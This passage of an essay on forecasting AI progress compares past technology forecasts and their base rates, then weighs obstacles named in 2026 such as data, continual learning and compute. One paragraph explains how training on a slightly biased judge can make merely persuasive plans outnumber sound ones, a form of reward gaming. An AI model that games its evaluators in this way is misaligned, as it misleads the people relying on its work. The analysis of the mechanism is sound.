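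HIV prevention improved greatly without a vaccine. Scientists found that drugs that stop HIV from multiplying in people who have it can also protect people who don't. In a trial published in 2010, a daily pill cut infections by 44% overall, and by much more among those who took it regularly. A newer drug, lenacapavir, is injected every six months. In a trial reported in 2024, none of the 2,134 women who were given it caught HIV, compared with 16 of 1,068 who were given daily pills. American regulators approved it for prevention in June 2025.

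Lenacapavir does most of what Heckler's audience hoped a vaccine would do for people who can get the injections. But its protection wears off, so health services have to keep paying for it and reaching people twice a year. A vaccine that gave lasting immunity after a few doses would be much easier to provide in poor countries. About 1.3 million people still caught HIV in 2024.

### The six cases compared

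The table lists these cases alongside machine translation, general AI and driverless cars. All six were chosen because they are well-known failures, so they illustrate how such forecasts fail but can't be used to estimate how often they do.

| Prediction | Delay | How well people understood the obstacle | Did a substitute route appear? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine translation in important fields within three to five years (Dostert, 1954) | About half a century | Poorly in 1954; by 1960 Bar-Hillel could state the cause but knew no remedy | Yes, learning from large collections of text |
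| Machines able to do any human work within 20 years (Simon, 1960) | 46 years so far | Poorly | Partly, through neural networks, but the goal remains unmet |
| Self-driving cars for ordinary people within five years (Brin, 2012) | About three years | They knew the cause but not how much work remained | Yes, taxis in mapped areas instead of private cars |
| Controlled fusion within 20 years (Bhabha, 1955) | 47 years to ignition; 51 years so far for electricity | They knew the target but not how plasma would behave | Lasers achieved ignition, but no route has yet led to a power plant |
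| 10 GHz processors within five to ten years (Intel, 2000) | At least 16 years so far | Very well, except that nobody knew a remedy | Yes for computing in general, through multiple cores and specialised chips |
| HIV vaccine ready for testing in about two years (Heckler, 1984) | About 16 months to the first trial; no effective vaccine after 42 years | Poorly | Yes for prevention, through drugs |

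Understanding an obstacle didn't guarantee a good forecast. Intel's engineers understood theirs better than anyone else in the table, but their forecast was still far off because they expected to find a remedy as they had before. Their knowledge did let them work on multiple cores before clock speeds stalled. Fusion and vaccine researchers had no comparable warning of what would go wrong, and took decades to find out.

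Computing and HIV prevention kept advancing through substitutes after the predicted routes had failed. Solar panels and wind turbines now provide cheap low-carbon electricity, which was part of the reason for wanting fusion, but they don't bring a fusion power plant any closer.

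## How often forecasts of progress and forecasts of limits come true

To find out how often forecasts fail, researchers need a base rate, not just a list of famous failures. The base rate is the share of forecasts in a whole collection that came true. In several collections of technology forecasts, it was between a third and a half. Forecasts about computing came true much more often.

### Long-range technology forecasts

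In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which listed 100 technical innovations they thought very likely by the end of the century. *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (Albright, 2002) reports how eight experts rated each forecast on a five-point scale. A forecast counted as accurate if its average rating was at least "okay", which meant a good prediction that had come true.

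About 45% of the forecasts passed. In computing and communication about 80% did, compared with about half or less in every other field. Albright attributed the difference to long, steady trends in computing that forecasters could extend. The judges gave some of their highest marks to the forecasts of cheap worldwide communication and the use of computers throughout business, and some of their lowest to those of human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives.

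Kahn and Wiener had expected to do far better. Muehlhauser (2016) points out in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"* that they said they would probably agree with 90–95% of the estimates. They also listed 25 "less likely" innovations separately, with odds ranging from 5 to 1 against to 5 to 1 on (about 17% to 83%). Anything on the main list should therefore have had a better than 83% chance, so at least 83 of the 100 innovations should have arrived.

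Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, tested nine attributes of forecasts and found that only the forecasting method and the length of time ahead made a statistically significant difference to accuracy. Shorter-term forecasts were more accurate than longer-term ones, and quantitative methods were more accurate than qualitative ones. Experts were best at predicting whether something would happen, but quantitative methods were better at predicting when. Forecasts about computers and robots were again more accurate than others, though nothing in the data explained why. A larger study from the same project checked 1,055 forecasts and reached similar conclusions, according to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026).

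If AI researchers are like the experts in these studies, their forecasts that someone will overcome an obstacle deserve more trust than their forecasts of when it will happen.

Mullins (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, checked 435 forecasts that looked at least ten years ahead, on subjects from technology to population. A forecast succeeded if the event happened within 30% of the forecast period before or after the predicted date, so a forecast made in 1970 for 2000 succeeded if the event came between 1991 and 2009. Overall, 35% of the forecasts succeeded, as did 37% of those about technology. The table gives the results for each method with at least ten forecasts.

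| Method | Forecasts checked | Succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Extending measured trends | 80 | 48% |
| Describing trends without numbers | 37 | 41% |
| Mathematical models | 109 | 38% |
| Scenarios and games | 133 | 30% |
| Expert opinion | 61 | 16% |

The 16% for expert opinion deserves little weight, because all but one of those forecasts came from a single 1964 study by the RAND Corporation. Some were strange, such as the prediction that soldiers would have a lightweight rocket weapon by 1984, even though the American army had introduced the bazooka in 1942. The figure for measured trends is also uncertain, because nearly all of those forecasts came from three reports, whose success rates ranged from 20% to 68%. The choice of report may therefore have mattered more than the method.

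Unlike Fye and colleagues, Mullins found that forecasts for more than 20 years ahead did no worse than those for ten. This is partly because the 30% rule allows an error of three years either way in a ten-year forecast but nine years in a 30-year one, a difference that would matter to a company deciding when to build a factory.

Muehlhauser commissioned Mullins's study and still found it hard to learn from. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019), he explains that old forecasts are often too vague to score, that forecasters rarely said how confident they were, and that it is usually unclear how hard the questions were. The programmer Dan Luu has scored the records of well-known futurists. He gives the economist Bryan Caplan 100%, but Caplan mostly made very conservative predictions and bet against people who had made bad ones. Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-term forecasts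 of military technologies for a 20–30 year horizon*, judged a set of forecasts from the 1990s to be quite accurate, which may mean the forecasters were good or the questions were easy. A base rate of 40% is therefore only a rough starting point.

### Extending a trend in costs

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, avoided most of these problems by making their own forecasts with a fixed rule. They collected cost records for 66 technologies, from transistors to beer, and kept the 53 whose costs had clearly fallen. For each technology, they pretended to be in an earlier year, calculated the average yearly change in cost over the previous five years, and extended that trend by up to 20 years. This gave them 6,391 forecasts to compare with actual costs.

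In a simplified form of their model, the typical error is

error = *K* × √(*τ* + *τ*²/*m*)

Here *τ* is the number of years ahead, *m* is the number of past yearly changes used to estimate the trend, and *K* measures how much a typical year departs from the trend. The error is measured in the natural logarithm of the cost. The first term under the square root reflects the accumulated chance events of future years. The second comes from misjudging the trend, and it grows faster because an error in the slope puts the forecast further off each year. With five past changes, the typical error is about nine times as large for a forecast 20 years ahead as for one year ahead.

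Farmer and Lafond found that *K* is larger for technologies that improve faster. It is about 0.1 when costs fall by 10% a year and about 0.4 when they fall by 40%. With ten years of data, a forecaster looking ten years ahead would typically misjudge the cost by a factor of about 1.5 for the slower technology and about 6 for the faster one. But the faster technology also makes up a given gap in cost sooner, so for both technologies the forecast of when the cost will reach a given level is typically wrong by about four years. The true error is probably five or six years, because good and bad years tend to come in runs, which roughly doubles the squared error.

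Someone forecasting human-level AI by extending a trend would face at least this much uncertainty, and would also have to decide what point on the trend counts as human-level. It is easy to tell when solar panels have halved in price, but nobody knows what score on a capability index corresponds to being able to do all of a researcher's job. The forecaster could therefore predict the scores correctly and still be wrong about when AI reaches human level.

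The study can't show how often progress stops altogether, because Farmer and Lafond left out 13 technologies without clear improvement, including nuclear electricity, whose cost rose. Someone making a forecast in 1970 wouldn't have known which technologies to leave out. Even among the 53 technologies in the study, progress was slightly slower than predicted in forecasts more than about 11 years ahead, though there were fewer data at that distance. Some trends also changed abruptly, but not often enough to make the forecasts useless. The results are fairly good evidence that a measured trend will continue for several years, and forecasters can extend the trend without knowing how engineers will keep it going.

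### Dated predictions of human-level AI

In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) studied 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive, made from the 1950s onwards, and reduced each to a single year. Gaps of 50 years between predictions were common. About a third put human-level AI 16 to 25 years away, and the 15 predictions whose dates had already passed showed a similar pattern. They found little support for the popular theory that people expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from dying. Of the 55 predictors whose lifespan they could estimate, only 12 chose a date within five years of their own expected death.

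They also mistakenly reported that experts' predictions looked the same as everyone else's. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, traced the error to a misread spreadsheet column, which recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority, not whether the person who made it was an expert. Rodney Brooks and the inventor Ray Kurzweil each appeared in both groups. Sotala (2016) acknowledged the error in a post with the same title.

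These predictions can't provide a base rate. Human-level AI hadn't arrived by 2012, so every prediction of an earlier date failed, and fifteen failed predictions of the same event are much closer to one observation than to 15.

Armstrong and Sotala's distinction between *grind* and *insight* is more useful. Grind is hard but familiar work, and people can often estimate how long it will take. Even video games, which require much creative work, usually come out within a reasonable time of the announced date. Insight is a new idea, and its timing is much harder to predict. Their example was the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers posed in 1859, and they noted that mathematicians seldom try to predict when such problems will be solved.

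Armstrong and Sotala concluded that people who forecast AI from growing computing power or money must first show that no new insight is needed. Forecasters can't show this when an obstacle is poorly understood.

### Limits that kept moving

Forecasts that a technology will stop improving don't have an obviously better record than forecasts of progress. In *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, Wise (1976) compared Americans' predictions from that period with what happened. Fewer than half had come true or were on the way to doing so. Predictions that things would stay the same were about as accurate as predictions of change, and technical expertise made little difference.

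In *Of Life Cycles Real and Imaginary* (1995), the economist Rebecca Henderson studied a limit that experts forecast repeatedly and engineers kept passing. Optical lithography is the use of light to print circuit patterns on chips. A lens projects the pattern onto a silicon wafer coated with a light-sensitive material called resist. The width of the smallest line it can print is

width = *k* × *λ* / *NA*

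where *λ* is the wavelength of the light and *NA*, the numerical aperture, measures how wide a cone of light the lens can gather. The factor *k* depends on the resist, the pattern and how well the manufacturer controls the process.

A leading machine of the late 1970s used light with a wavelength of 436 nanometres and a lens with an *NA* of 0.28. With a *k* of 0.8, typical of the time, it could print lines about 1,250 nanometres wide. Many engineers expected printing with light to fail at around 1,000 nanometres, and several companies worked on replacing light with X-rays or electron beams. By the time Henderson published her study, manufacturers were using light to print lines about 350 nanometres wide.

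The formula was correct, but the forecasters treated some of its values as fixed when engineers could still improve them. They underestimated how good lenses would become and how much better resists would lower *k*. They also overestimated the depth of focus, the range over which the image stays sharp, that chipmakers would need. Doubling *NA* halves line width but cuts the depth of focus to a quarter. This seemed to rule out much larger lenses because wafers were uneven, but chipmakers learned to make wafers flatter and control their processes more closely, so they could work with a much shallower focus.

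The method kept improving for many years after Henderson's study. In air, *NA* can't exceed 1, but engineers put water between the lens and the wafer and raised it to 1.35. With a wavelength of 193 nanometres and a *k* of 0.28, the width is about 40 nanometres, a 31-fold improvement on the machine of the late 1970s. The shorter wavelength accounts for a factor of only 2.3, and the rest came from *NA* and *k*, which forecasters had thought were near their limits.

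There was a real limit further on, because *k* can't fall below 0.25 for a dense pattern of lines printed in one exposure. Manufacturers got past this by splitting a pattern across several exposures, which cost more, and from 2019 some used extreme ultraviolet light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. People who said that chipmakers would eventually need something new were right, but they expected this decades too early.

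The forecasters of processor speed made the opposite mistake by expecting engineers to get around a limit that came from physics. Readers can test a claimed limit on AI by checking whether each number in the argument comes from physics or mathematics, or only from what engineers can do at present. LeCun's argument about long texts failed this test because it relied on the rate of uncorrected mistakes, which researchers could lower.

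Henderson chose a case in which the limit had moved, so the case shows why forecasts of limits fail but not how often. Wise's result is a better guide to how often they fail, although it is old and covers only the United States. On that evidence, a prediction that AI will stop improving needs as much support as a prediction that it will continue to improve.

### Recent forecasts about AI

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and superforecasters, people with an excellent record in forecasting competitions, to predict progress in AI. The institute's 2025 report, *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, gives the average probabilities they had assigned to the results that AI later achieved.

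| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU, multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects | 25.0% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY, questions about long passages | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both groups expected too little progress, and the superforecasters, who had the better general record, expected less than the experts. They may have relied too much on the base rate that most things change slowly. But the four results aren't independent, because much the same advances in language models produced all of them. A forecaster who underestimated those advances would have been wrong on all four.

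An earlier project, organised by the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt, had a similar outcome. In 2021 its forecasters expected the best score on MATH to be about 13% the following June, and it was 50%. But people don't always underestimate technical progress, even in AI. Steinhardt's forecasters expected slightly too much progress in recognising images altered to fool a model, and participants in the institute's tournament were too optimistic about some other technologies, such as cheap green hydrogen.

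Forecasts for 2025 were closer. Epoch AI reviewed predictions that several hundred people made around the start of that year. Their typical forecasts of benchmark scores were fairly accurate, with some too high and others too low, but the leading AI companies' revenue was nearly twice what the forecasters had expected. Forecasting one year ahead is easier than forecasting two or three, so the improvement doesn't prove that forecasters had learned from their mistakes.

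Other forecasters expected too much. *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, describes AI systems taking over AI research and becoming far more capable than people by the end of 2027. When they graded their predictions for 2025, they estimated that progress on the measures they could quantify had been roughly 65% as fast as in the scenario. At that rate, progress that the scenario expected to take two years would take about three. They judged most of their qualitative predictions to be on schedule.

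A grade of 65% is compatible with very fast progress, since the scenario was among the most aggressive published in such detail. The grade also covers only 2025. If METR is right that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast by October 2026, part of the gap may have closed since. But the scenario's later steps depend on AI doing most of the research, and a good score on the early steps is weak evidence about the later ones.

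### Whether insiders know better

People who work at AI companies see results long before the public does. They also have money and reputations at stake, and their confidence may depend on their job.

In *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), a study of missile guidance, the sociologist Donald MacKenzie described a pattern he called the *certainty trough*. People who produce technical knowledge are fairly uncertain about it because they know how many judgements went into each result. People who are committed to the technology but only use the results are the least uncertain. People who distrust the institution or support a rival technology are the most uncertain. The name comes from the shape of a graph of uncertainty against distance from the laboratory, where the users are at the bottom of a dip.

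The 1958 fusion announcement fits this pattern, because Cockcroft, the laboratory's director, was more certain than his colleague Thonemann. At an AI company, the researchers who train models correspond to MacKenzie's producers, and investors and sales staff correspond to his users. Chief executives who used to be researchers are harder to place in either group.

The pattern has exceptions. In a 2005 study of climate scientists, the anthropologist Myanna Lahsen found that people who built climate models were sometimes less aware of the models' faults than colleagues who compared the models with observations. Model builders may have spent years on their work and want it to succeed. MacKenzie's trough also describes how certain people are, not how accurate they are.

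People also choose their employers partly because of what they already believe. After Grace found the error in the 2012 study, Armstrong divided the predictions by group. Among people working specifically on AGI, 54% of predictions put human-level AI 10 to 25 years ahead and 8% put it more than 75 years ahead. Among other AI researchers, the figures were 27% and 23%. The samples were small, but the difference is what we would expect if people who thought AGI was near were more likely to work on it. Forecasts from today's staff at leading companies may therefore reflect the beliefs they had when they joined as well as what they have learned since.

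Commercial interest can bias forecasts for a long time. Farmer and Lafond cite forecasts that underestimated the cost of American nuclear power by a factor of about three for several decades. AI companies need investors to believe in future progress, and their employees often own shares. Companies that spend their own money on chips probably do believe their forecasts, but they can still be wrong, as Intel was about processor speed. Critics have interests too, since a career or a rival research programme can depend on current methods failing.

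Private information has nevertheless been valuable in AI. OpenAI's researchers knew that their pretraining had stalled while outsiders were still guessing, and they knew about their first reasoning model before its release. They therefore had better grounds than the public both to worry about pretraining and to expect progress anyway. METR's staff learned things at Anthropic that they couldn't publish.

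This advantage probably lasts until internal results reach the public, which usually takes months, or perhaps a year or two for a new line of research. Insiders deserve considerable trust when they describe a model that already exists or a method that works at small scale. They deserve less when they predict ten years without a serious obstacle, because they have no private information about problems that nobody has found. Wise's finding that specific expertise didn't improve accuracy is consistent with this, although it can't be applied directly to people with access to secret results.

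### Choosing a reference class

A forecaster who wants to use these records has to choose a reference class, the set of past cases that AI most resembles. Computing seems the natural choice, and would justify a starting probability of about 80%. But many of the successful computing forecasts on Kahn and Wiener's list were for things that cheaper and faster hardware would make possible. They are a good comparison for a forecast that AI will become cheaper, or will keep improving on tests where more compute reliably raises scores, but a poor one for a forecast that depends on an idea no one has had yet.

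Computing and the technologies that Farmer and Lafond studied are the best comparisons for judging whether AI will keep improving over the next few years. Cost trends are also a reasonable guide to whether progress will keep its present pace, as long as spending and the supply of chips grow as they have in the past. Recent forecasts of benchmark scores can help with predictions a year or two ahead. They suggest that well-informed people have underestimated scores more often than they have overestimated them, but the forecasts cover only a few years and largely reflect the same advances.

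The closest match for a prediction that AI will reach a specified level by a specified date is long-range technology forecasts, roughly 35–45% of which have come true. If reaching that level also depends on overcoming a poorly understood obstacle, ambitious research goals are a better comparison. Davidson estimated a 25% chance of achieving such a goal within 100 years, after allowing for failures missing from his list. That figure is probably too low for AI, because AI research has far more money and computing power than most of those projects had, but nobody can say by how much.

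The choice of reference class matters most when there is little direct evidence. Suppose three forecasters estimate the chance that AI will reach a certain milestone on time. One compares the milestone with computing and starts at 80%, another with long-range forecasts in general and starts at 40%, and a third with hard unsolved problems and starts at 10%. They then see a result that is three times as likely if AI will reach the milestone on time as if it won't. Their estimates rise to 92%, 67% and 25%, so they still disagree widely. If the result were 30 times as likely, their estimates would rise to 99%, 95% and 77%.

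Researchers who understand an obstacle can sometimes produce strong evidence that they will overcome it, for example by showing that a remedy works on small models and works better as the models grow. If they don't understand the obstacle, the evidence is usually weak, and the forecast depends mainly on which reference class the forecaster chose at the start.

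## The main obstacles named in 2026 and how well each is understood

In 2026, people who doubted that AI would keep advancing usually pointed to one of four obstacles. Models need enormous amounts of training data, they don't learn lasting lessons on the job, they seem weaker at work that can't be checked automatically, and their chips and electricity cost a great deal. How well each obstacle is understood depends on whether researchers know its cause, can measure partial progress, have a remedy that works at small scale, and can put a limit on the effort required. It also matters whether they can work around the obstacle.

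### Training data and learning from few examples

Stanford University's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100) asks a panel of experts to assess the field every five years. The panel published its third report on 10 November 2026. It credited scaling with the main advances of the past five years but found that scaling was "running into data and compute constraints" (Smith, 2026, *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream*). New, high-quality data is in short supply, according to *Stanford's 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road* (Constantin, 2026). The panel expected models to get smaller and further gains to come mainly from better algorithms and longer reasoning.

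Twelve days later, OpenAI published the figures showing that its pretraining had improved quickly in 2026, so the shortage of new text clearly hadn't stopped pretraining from improving. The panel could still be right, because a company can learn to get more out of the same text while new text runs short.

Researchers know why text is running short, but they know much less about why models need so much of it. Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, at least 150,000 times the number of words a child needs to become fluent. The comparison is a little unfair, since the model also learned law, chemistry and dozens of languages, and the child can see and touch things. Amodei still called the difference "a genuine puzzle" when he spoke to Patel. He suggested that training has to do some of what evolution did for the brain, but that idea gives no estimate of how much data a better method would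 need.

Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) replies in detail to people who see data as a lasting obstacle. Forethought is a research group that studies the arrival of advanced AI, and an intelligence explosion is a period of rapid progress in which AI systems improve AI, which speeds up further improvement. The essay distinguishes three kinds of shortage: a company may need more data of a kind it already has, better examples of skills its data already covers, or data on skills its data doesn't cover at all. For instance, code is plentiful, but there are few records of a good researcher deciding which idea to drop.

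Companies can buy some of the missing training data. OpenAI has reportedly paid former investment bankers to build financial models as training examples, and the startup Mechanize turns real software into exercises. Forethought calculates that 1,000 people in one job could record about 300 years of experience in four months. The cost of recording one job is easy to estimate, but AI companies would have to repeat the process for thousands of jobs. Nobody knows whether 300 years would be enough for a model that learns as slowly as today's do.

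The other remedy is a method that learns from fewer examples, and one exists at small scale. In 2021, a program called EfficientZero learned Atari video games from about two hours of play each and outscored human testers on average. This is only modest evidence that such a method could learn an accountant's job, because a game has a clear score and fixed rules.

Forethought expects AI itself to find the better method, in these steps:

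1. AI systems become as good at AI research as people are.
2. They make rapid progress inside a data center, where they can reuse the same data in experiment after experiment.
3. They discover a method that learns from as few examples as a person needs.
4. The method also works outside the data center, because learning methods tend to transfer well. The AlphaZero program, for example, mastered both chess and Go with one method, although a network trained on chess can't play Go.

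Companies would then need only about as much data on each job as a human trainee gets.

Forethought mainly argues that a shortage of data won't hold back AI that already matches human researchers. This isn't circular, because the argument states step 1 as a condition. It would be circular to use the same reasoning against a critic who thinks the shortage will prevent AI from matching researchers in the first place, since replying that AI researchers will solve it assumes what the critic denies. Forethought concedes that data might significantly delay step 1, and that limited data is already reducing the gains from larger pretraining runs. Readers who take the essay's title as a forecast for the next few years would therefore be assuming step 1, which the essay doesn't try to prove.

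Step 3 is also uncertain. Forethought admits that it is unclear how much better language models have become at learning from few examples when trained from scratch. Researchers' long record of cutting the compute needed for a given result doesn't show that they can cut the data as well. Forethought relies instead on the example of the human brain and on several possible routes, including synthetic data and having a trained model learn from material in its context. These are good reasons to think a solution exists, but they don't show when researchers will find it.

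Forethought also expects two complications once AI does the research. Models are competent with today's methods partly because people have written millions of posts and programs about them, and nobody will have written about the methods that AI invents. Data also becomes harder to improve once it surpasses the best human work, because there is no better human work to copy. Forethought argues that progress will slow but still accelerate, since these problems make every stage harder by about the same amount. For example, if three successive advances would have taken 12, 8 and 5.3 months, and each takes 50% longer, they take 18, 12 and 8 months, so progress still speeds up. But if the delay compounds, multiplying the times by 1.5, 1.5² and 1.5³, each advance takes 18 months and progress no longer speeds up. Forethought gives reasons to expect a constant delay, but no one can measure the delay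 until AI has begun inventing major methods of its own.

### Continual learning

Patel explained his doubts about continual learning using the example of his video editors, who become much more useful over several months as they learn what he and his audience like. He has also tried using language models for jobs such as picking the best clips from a transcript. He rated their work about seven out of ten, but he couldn't help them improve over time as he would an employee. He doubted that AI would change the world much without the ability to learn in this way.

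Amodei answered that programmers seldom complain that a model hasn't worked at the company for a year, because it reads the company's code at the start of a task and learns in minutes what a new employee might need six months to learn. He thought that broad training, together with what a model can learn from the text it is given, might be enough for his "country of geniuses". He also saw a good chance that researchers would solve continual learning itself within a year or two, by about early 2028 at the latest.

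Patel replied that programming is a special case because the code is a written record of most of what a worker needs to know. Few other jobs have such a record. The objection is strong because Amodei's best evidence comes from the field where the workaround works best. It counts against a forecast that AI will soon be able to do nearly every job, but not against a forecast that AI will keep improving or even earn trillions of dollars.

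A model could remember more of a job by keeping its experience as text and rereading it, or through training that changes its weights.

Rereading requires a longer context, the text a model can take in at once. Amodei called this an engineering problem rather than a research problem. A model stores some intermediate results for every token in its context. In the 70-billion-weight version of Llama 3, these results take up about 0.33 megabytes per token, so a million tokens need 330 gigabytes, the memory of about four H100 chips. Patel imagined that six months of experience might take 10 million tokens or more, and 10 million would fill the memory of about 41 chips for one user. Newer designs store less per token, so Amodei may well be right that engineers can solve this part. But Patel added that people report worse results with very long contexts. Amodei thought this might happen because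 companies train models on shorter contexts than they later offer, an explanation researchers can test.

Changing the weights has a better-known difficulty, which researchers have studied since the 1980s under the name *catastrophic forgetting*. The same weights support many skills, so training on a new lesson can damage old ones. Adam Zweiger, Jyothish Pari and colleagues at MIT tried a partial remedy in *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025). Their small model read a passage, wrote its own study notes and trained on them. Its accuracy at answering questions about the passage without seeing it rose from about 33% to 47%. But as the model repeated this with new passages, it got worse at answering questions about earlier ones.

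The techniques that Forethought considers promising include a newer one called on-policy self-distillation. Researchers show a model some helpful material, then train it to respond the same way without it. This could let a model remember what it has read. Forethought wrote in September 2026 that learning from context was already far more efficient than training from scratch but still had "some pretty big weaknesses". The leading companies may have better unpublished results.

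Progress is hard to measure because people don't agree on what to measure. Patel said it was hard to define what employees gain in their first months. Researchers can test whether a model remembers a passage, but Patel wants a model that edits better in June than it did in January. Testing that directly takes six months, by which time the company has probably released a new model. The cause of this obstacle is partly known and some remedies work at small scale, but nobody can put a reliable limit on the work that remains.

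### Work that nobody can check automatically

Reinforcement learning rewards success, so it needs a way to tell good work from bad. A program can run thousands of short pieces of code in an hour and reward those that pass their tests. But it may take months to learn whether a research direction was a good choice. If each choice takes six months to judge, even 1,000 projects running at once would give only 2,000 results a year.

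Asking a person or another model to judge the work immediately is faster, but training on the verdicts of a slightly biased judge can reinforce the wrong behavior. Suppose a model writes sound plans and merely persuasive ones equally often, and the judge approves 50% of the sound plans and 60% of the persuasive ones. If each round of training scales the frequency of each kind in proportion to its approval rate, persuasive plans will outnumber sound ones by about 6.2 to 1 (1.2¹⁰) after ten rounds, and the ratio will keep growing with more training.

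Researchers can therefore state the cause of this obstacle clearly, but they disagree about how far skills learned on checkable tasks carry over to other work. Amodei told Patel that Anthropic already saw substantial carry-over. He compared it to pretraining, where GPT-1, trained on a narrow collection of fiction, did poorly on other kinds of text, while GPT-2, trained on a wide range of web pages, could continue patterns it had never seen. He expected reinforcement learning to generalize in the same way as companies applied it to more kinds of task. Even so, his one fundamental uncertainty on long timescales was about work such as planning a mission to Mars or writing a novel.

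Some months later, Forethought thought the carry-over was still fairly limited. Epoch AI also found that the recent acceleration was concentrated in programming and mathematics. The one measure without clear acceleration was WeirdML V2, which asks models to write machine-learning programs for unusual problems without using external tools. This may be because recent reinforcement learning hasn't concentrated on working that way. But Epoch had only about a year of earlier results to compare against and could easily have missed a change.

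METR tried to measure the gap directly in November 2026. Until then, its best-known measure, the length of task a model can complete, had used only tasks that a program could score. METR acknowledged that this made the tasks less open-ended and less dependent on judgment than real work, according to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*. For the update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) tested public models on work relevant to AI research, adding much longer tasks and more open-ended ones.

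On tasks of the first type, progress remained very fast. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can complete tasks that take a person about a working week. The length of task they can complete was doubling every 3.6 months, or about tenfold a year. At that rate, models would go from 40-hour tasks to 2,000-hour tasks, roughly a year's work, in about 20 months.

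The doubling time of METR's time horizons is better established than their lengths. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), the forum commenter ErnestScribbler reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long people need for each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but the lengths could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, a bias ErnestScribbler couldn't test for.

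Models did worse when the work required judgment. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), summarizing MIT Technology Review's coverage, describes two such tasks. In one, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's researchers, who scored the designs, considered none of them useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments less well than people did. But the best models had improved at designing tests. METR had rated such work "clearly below the bar" a year earlier and now rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar". The two findings about test design are compatible, because a design can meet a minimum standard and still be of no use to experts who already have better ideas.

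One step from "clearly below" to "borderline above" is too little to establish a trend, and METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish. Not knowing the rate of improvement matters more than the models' present level. Suppose two skills start out equal and each needs to improve 64-fold, or six doublings. A skill that doubles every four months gets there in two years, while one that doubles every eight months takes four. A forecaster who can measure only the current level can't tell which skill will take longer.

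In *"Unverifiable" tasks won't stop AI progress*, Todd (2026) thinks critics confuse AI being worse at a task with AI improving slowly at it. Todd looked for tasks on which AI wasn't improving rapidly and found hardly any, even in philosophy, where one benchmark contains more than a thousand arguments to assess. Research taste, conceptual reasoning and creative writing might be improving more slowly than average, but Todd puts harder-to-check skills in general only a couple of years behind. On this view, some tasks are just harder to check than others, so the usual training methods still work on them but take longer.

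Todd gives good evidence against the claim that AI improves only at mathematics and programming. The evidence is weaker for the hardest cases, such as philosophy and taste. Someone building a benchmark has to decide what counts as a good answer, so benchmarks in these subjects cover mainly the parts that people can grade.

Todd also argues that AI could find more efficient ways of learning within as little as a year, because the search is probably a checkable task. A researcher can train two small models on the same data and see which learns more. This would help Forethought's argument, since AI might then make the discovery before it matched people at every part of research. But results on small models don't always hold for large ones, which cost far more to test. Someone also has to decide which of the many methods that succeed on small models are worth testing on large ones.

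OpenAI has published figures from its own research staff. *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) reports that by September 2026 the company had built what it called an automated research intern, which could carry out well-defined tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set priorities and judged which ideas to pursue. In November OpenAI published a follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours and 79% of checks on training runs, but failed 75% of complex programming tasks related to running models. A program can usually test whether such code works and how fast it runs, so a lack of automatic checking is probably not the main reason for those failures.

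Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, used internal data from OpenAI and Google to argue that benchmarks greatly overstate what AI can do in real work. He compared two estimates of the length of task that models complete 80% of the time. The estimate based on benchmark scores was 33 times the estimate based on internal data for OpenAI's models, and 41 times for Google's. His figures imply that the internal estimates were about 12 minutes for OpenAI's models and about nine for Google's.

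The gap is large enough to matter, but part of it may come from the 80% standard. Naam discusses the objection that some of the tasks employees give to AI may be impossible. If one task in four were impossible at every length, no model could reach 80%. The benchmark figures are also extrapolated from general capability scores, not measured directly. A model that completes 46% of three-hour tasks can save researchers a lot of time even if it is reliable only on short ones. Naam's comparison is better evidence against forecasts that AI will soon replace researchers than against forecasts that it will keep helping them more.

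### Chips, power and money

Nobody has to discover why large training runs are expensive. The amount of calculation depends on the number of chips, their speed and how long they run. Suppose a data center draws one gigawatt, about the output of a large nuclear reactor, and each H100 chip needs 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and other equipment. The center can run about 714,000 chips. If each performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second for 100 days, the total is

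714,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴ × 8.64 × 10⁶ ≈ 2.5 × 10²⁷ operations

This is more than 100 times the usual estimate for GPT-4. For a run ten times larger in the same time, the company needs ten times the power, chips that do ten times as much per watt, or some combination of the two. In *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024), Epoch AI used similar calculations to estimate that a run of about 2 × 10²⁹ operations, 80 times the example above, would be feasible by 2030, with power and chip production among the tightest limits. The estimate is uncertain, but no one could make a similar calculation for continual learning.

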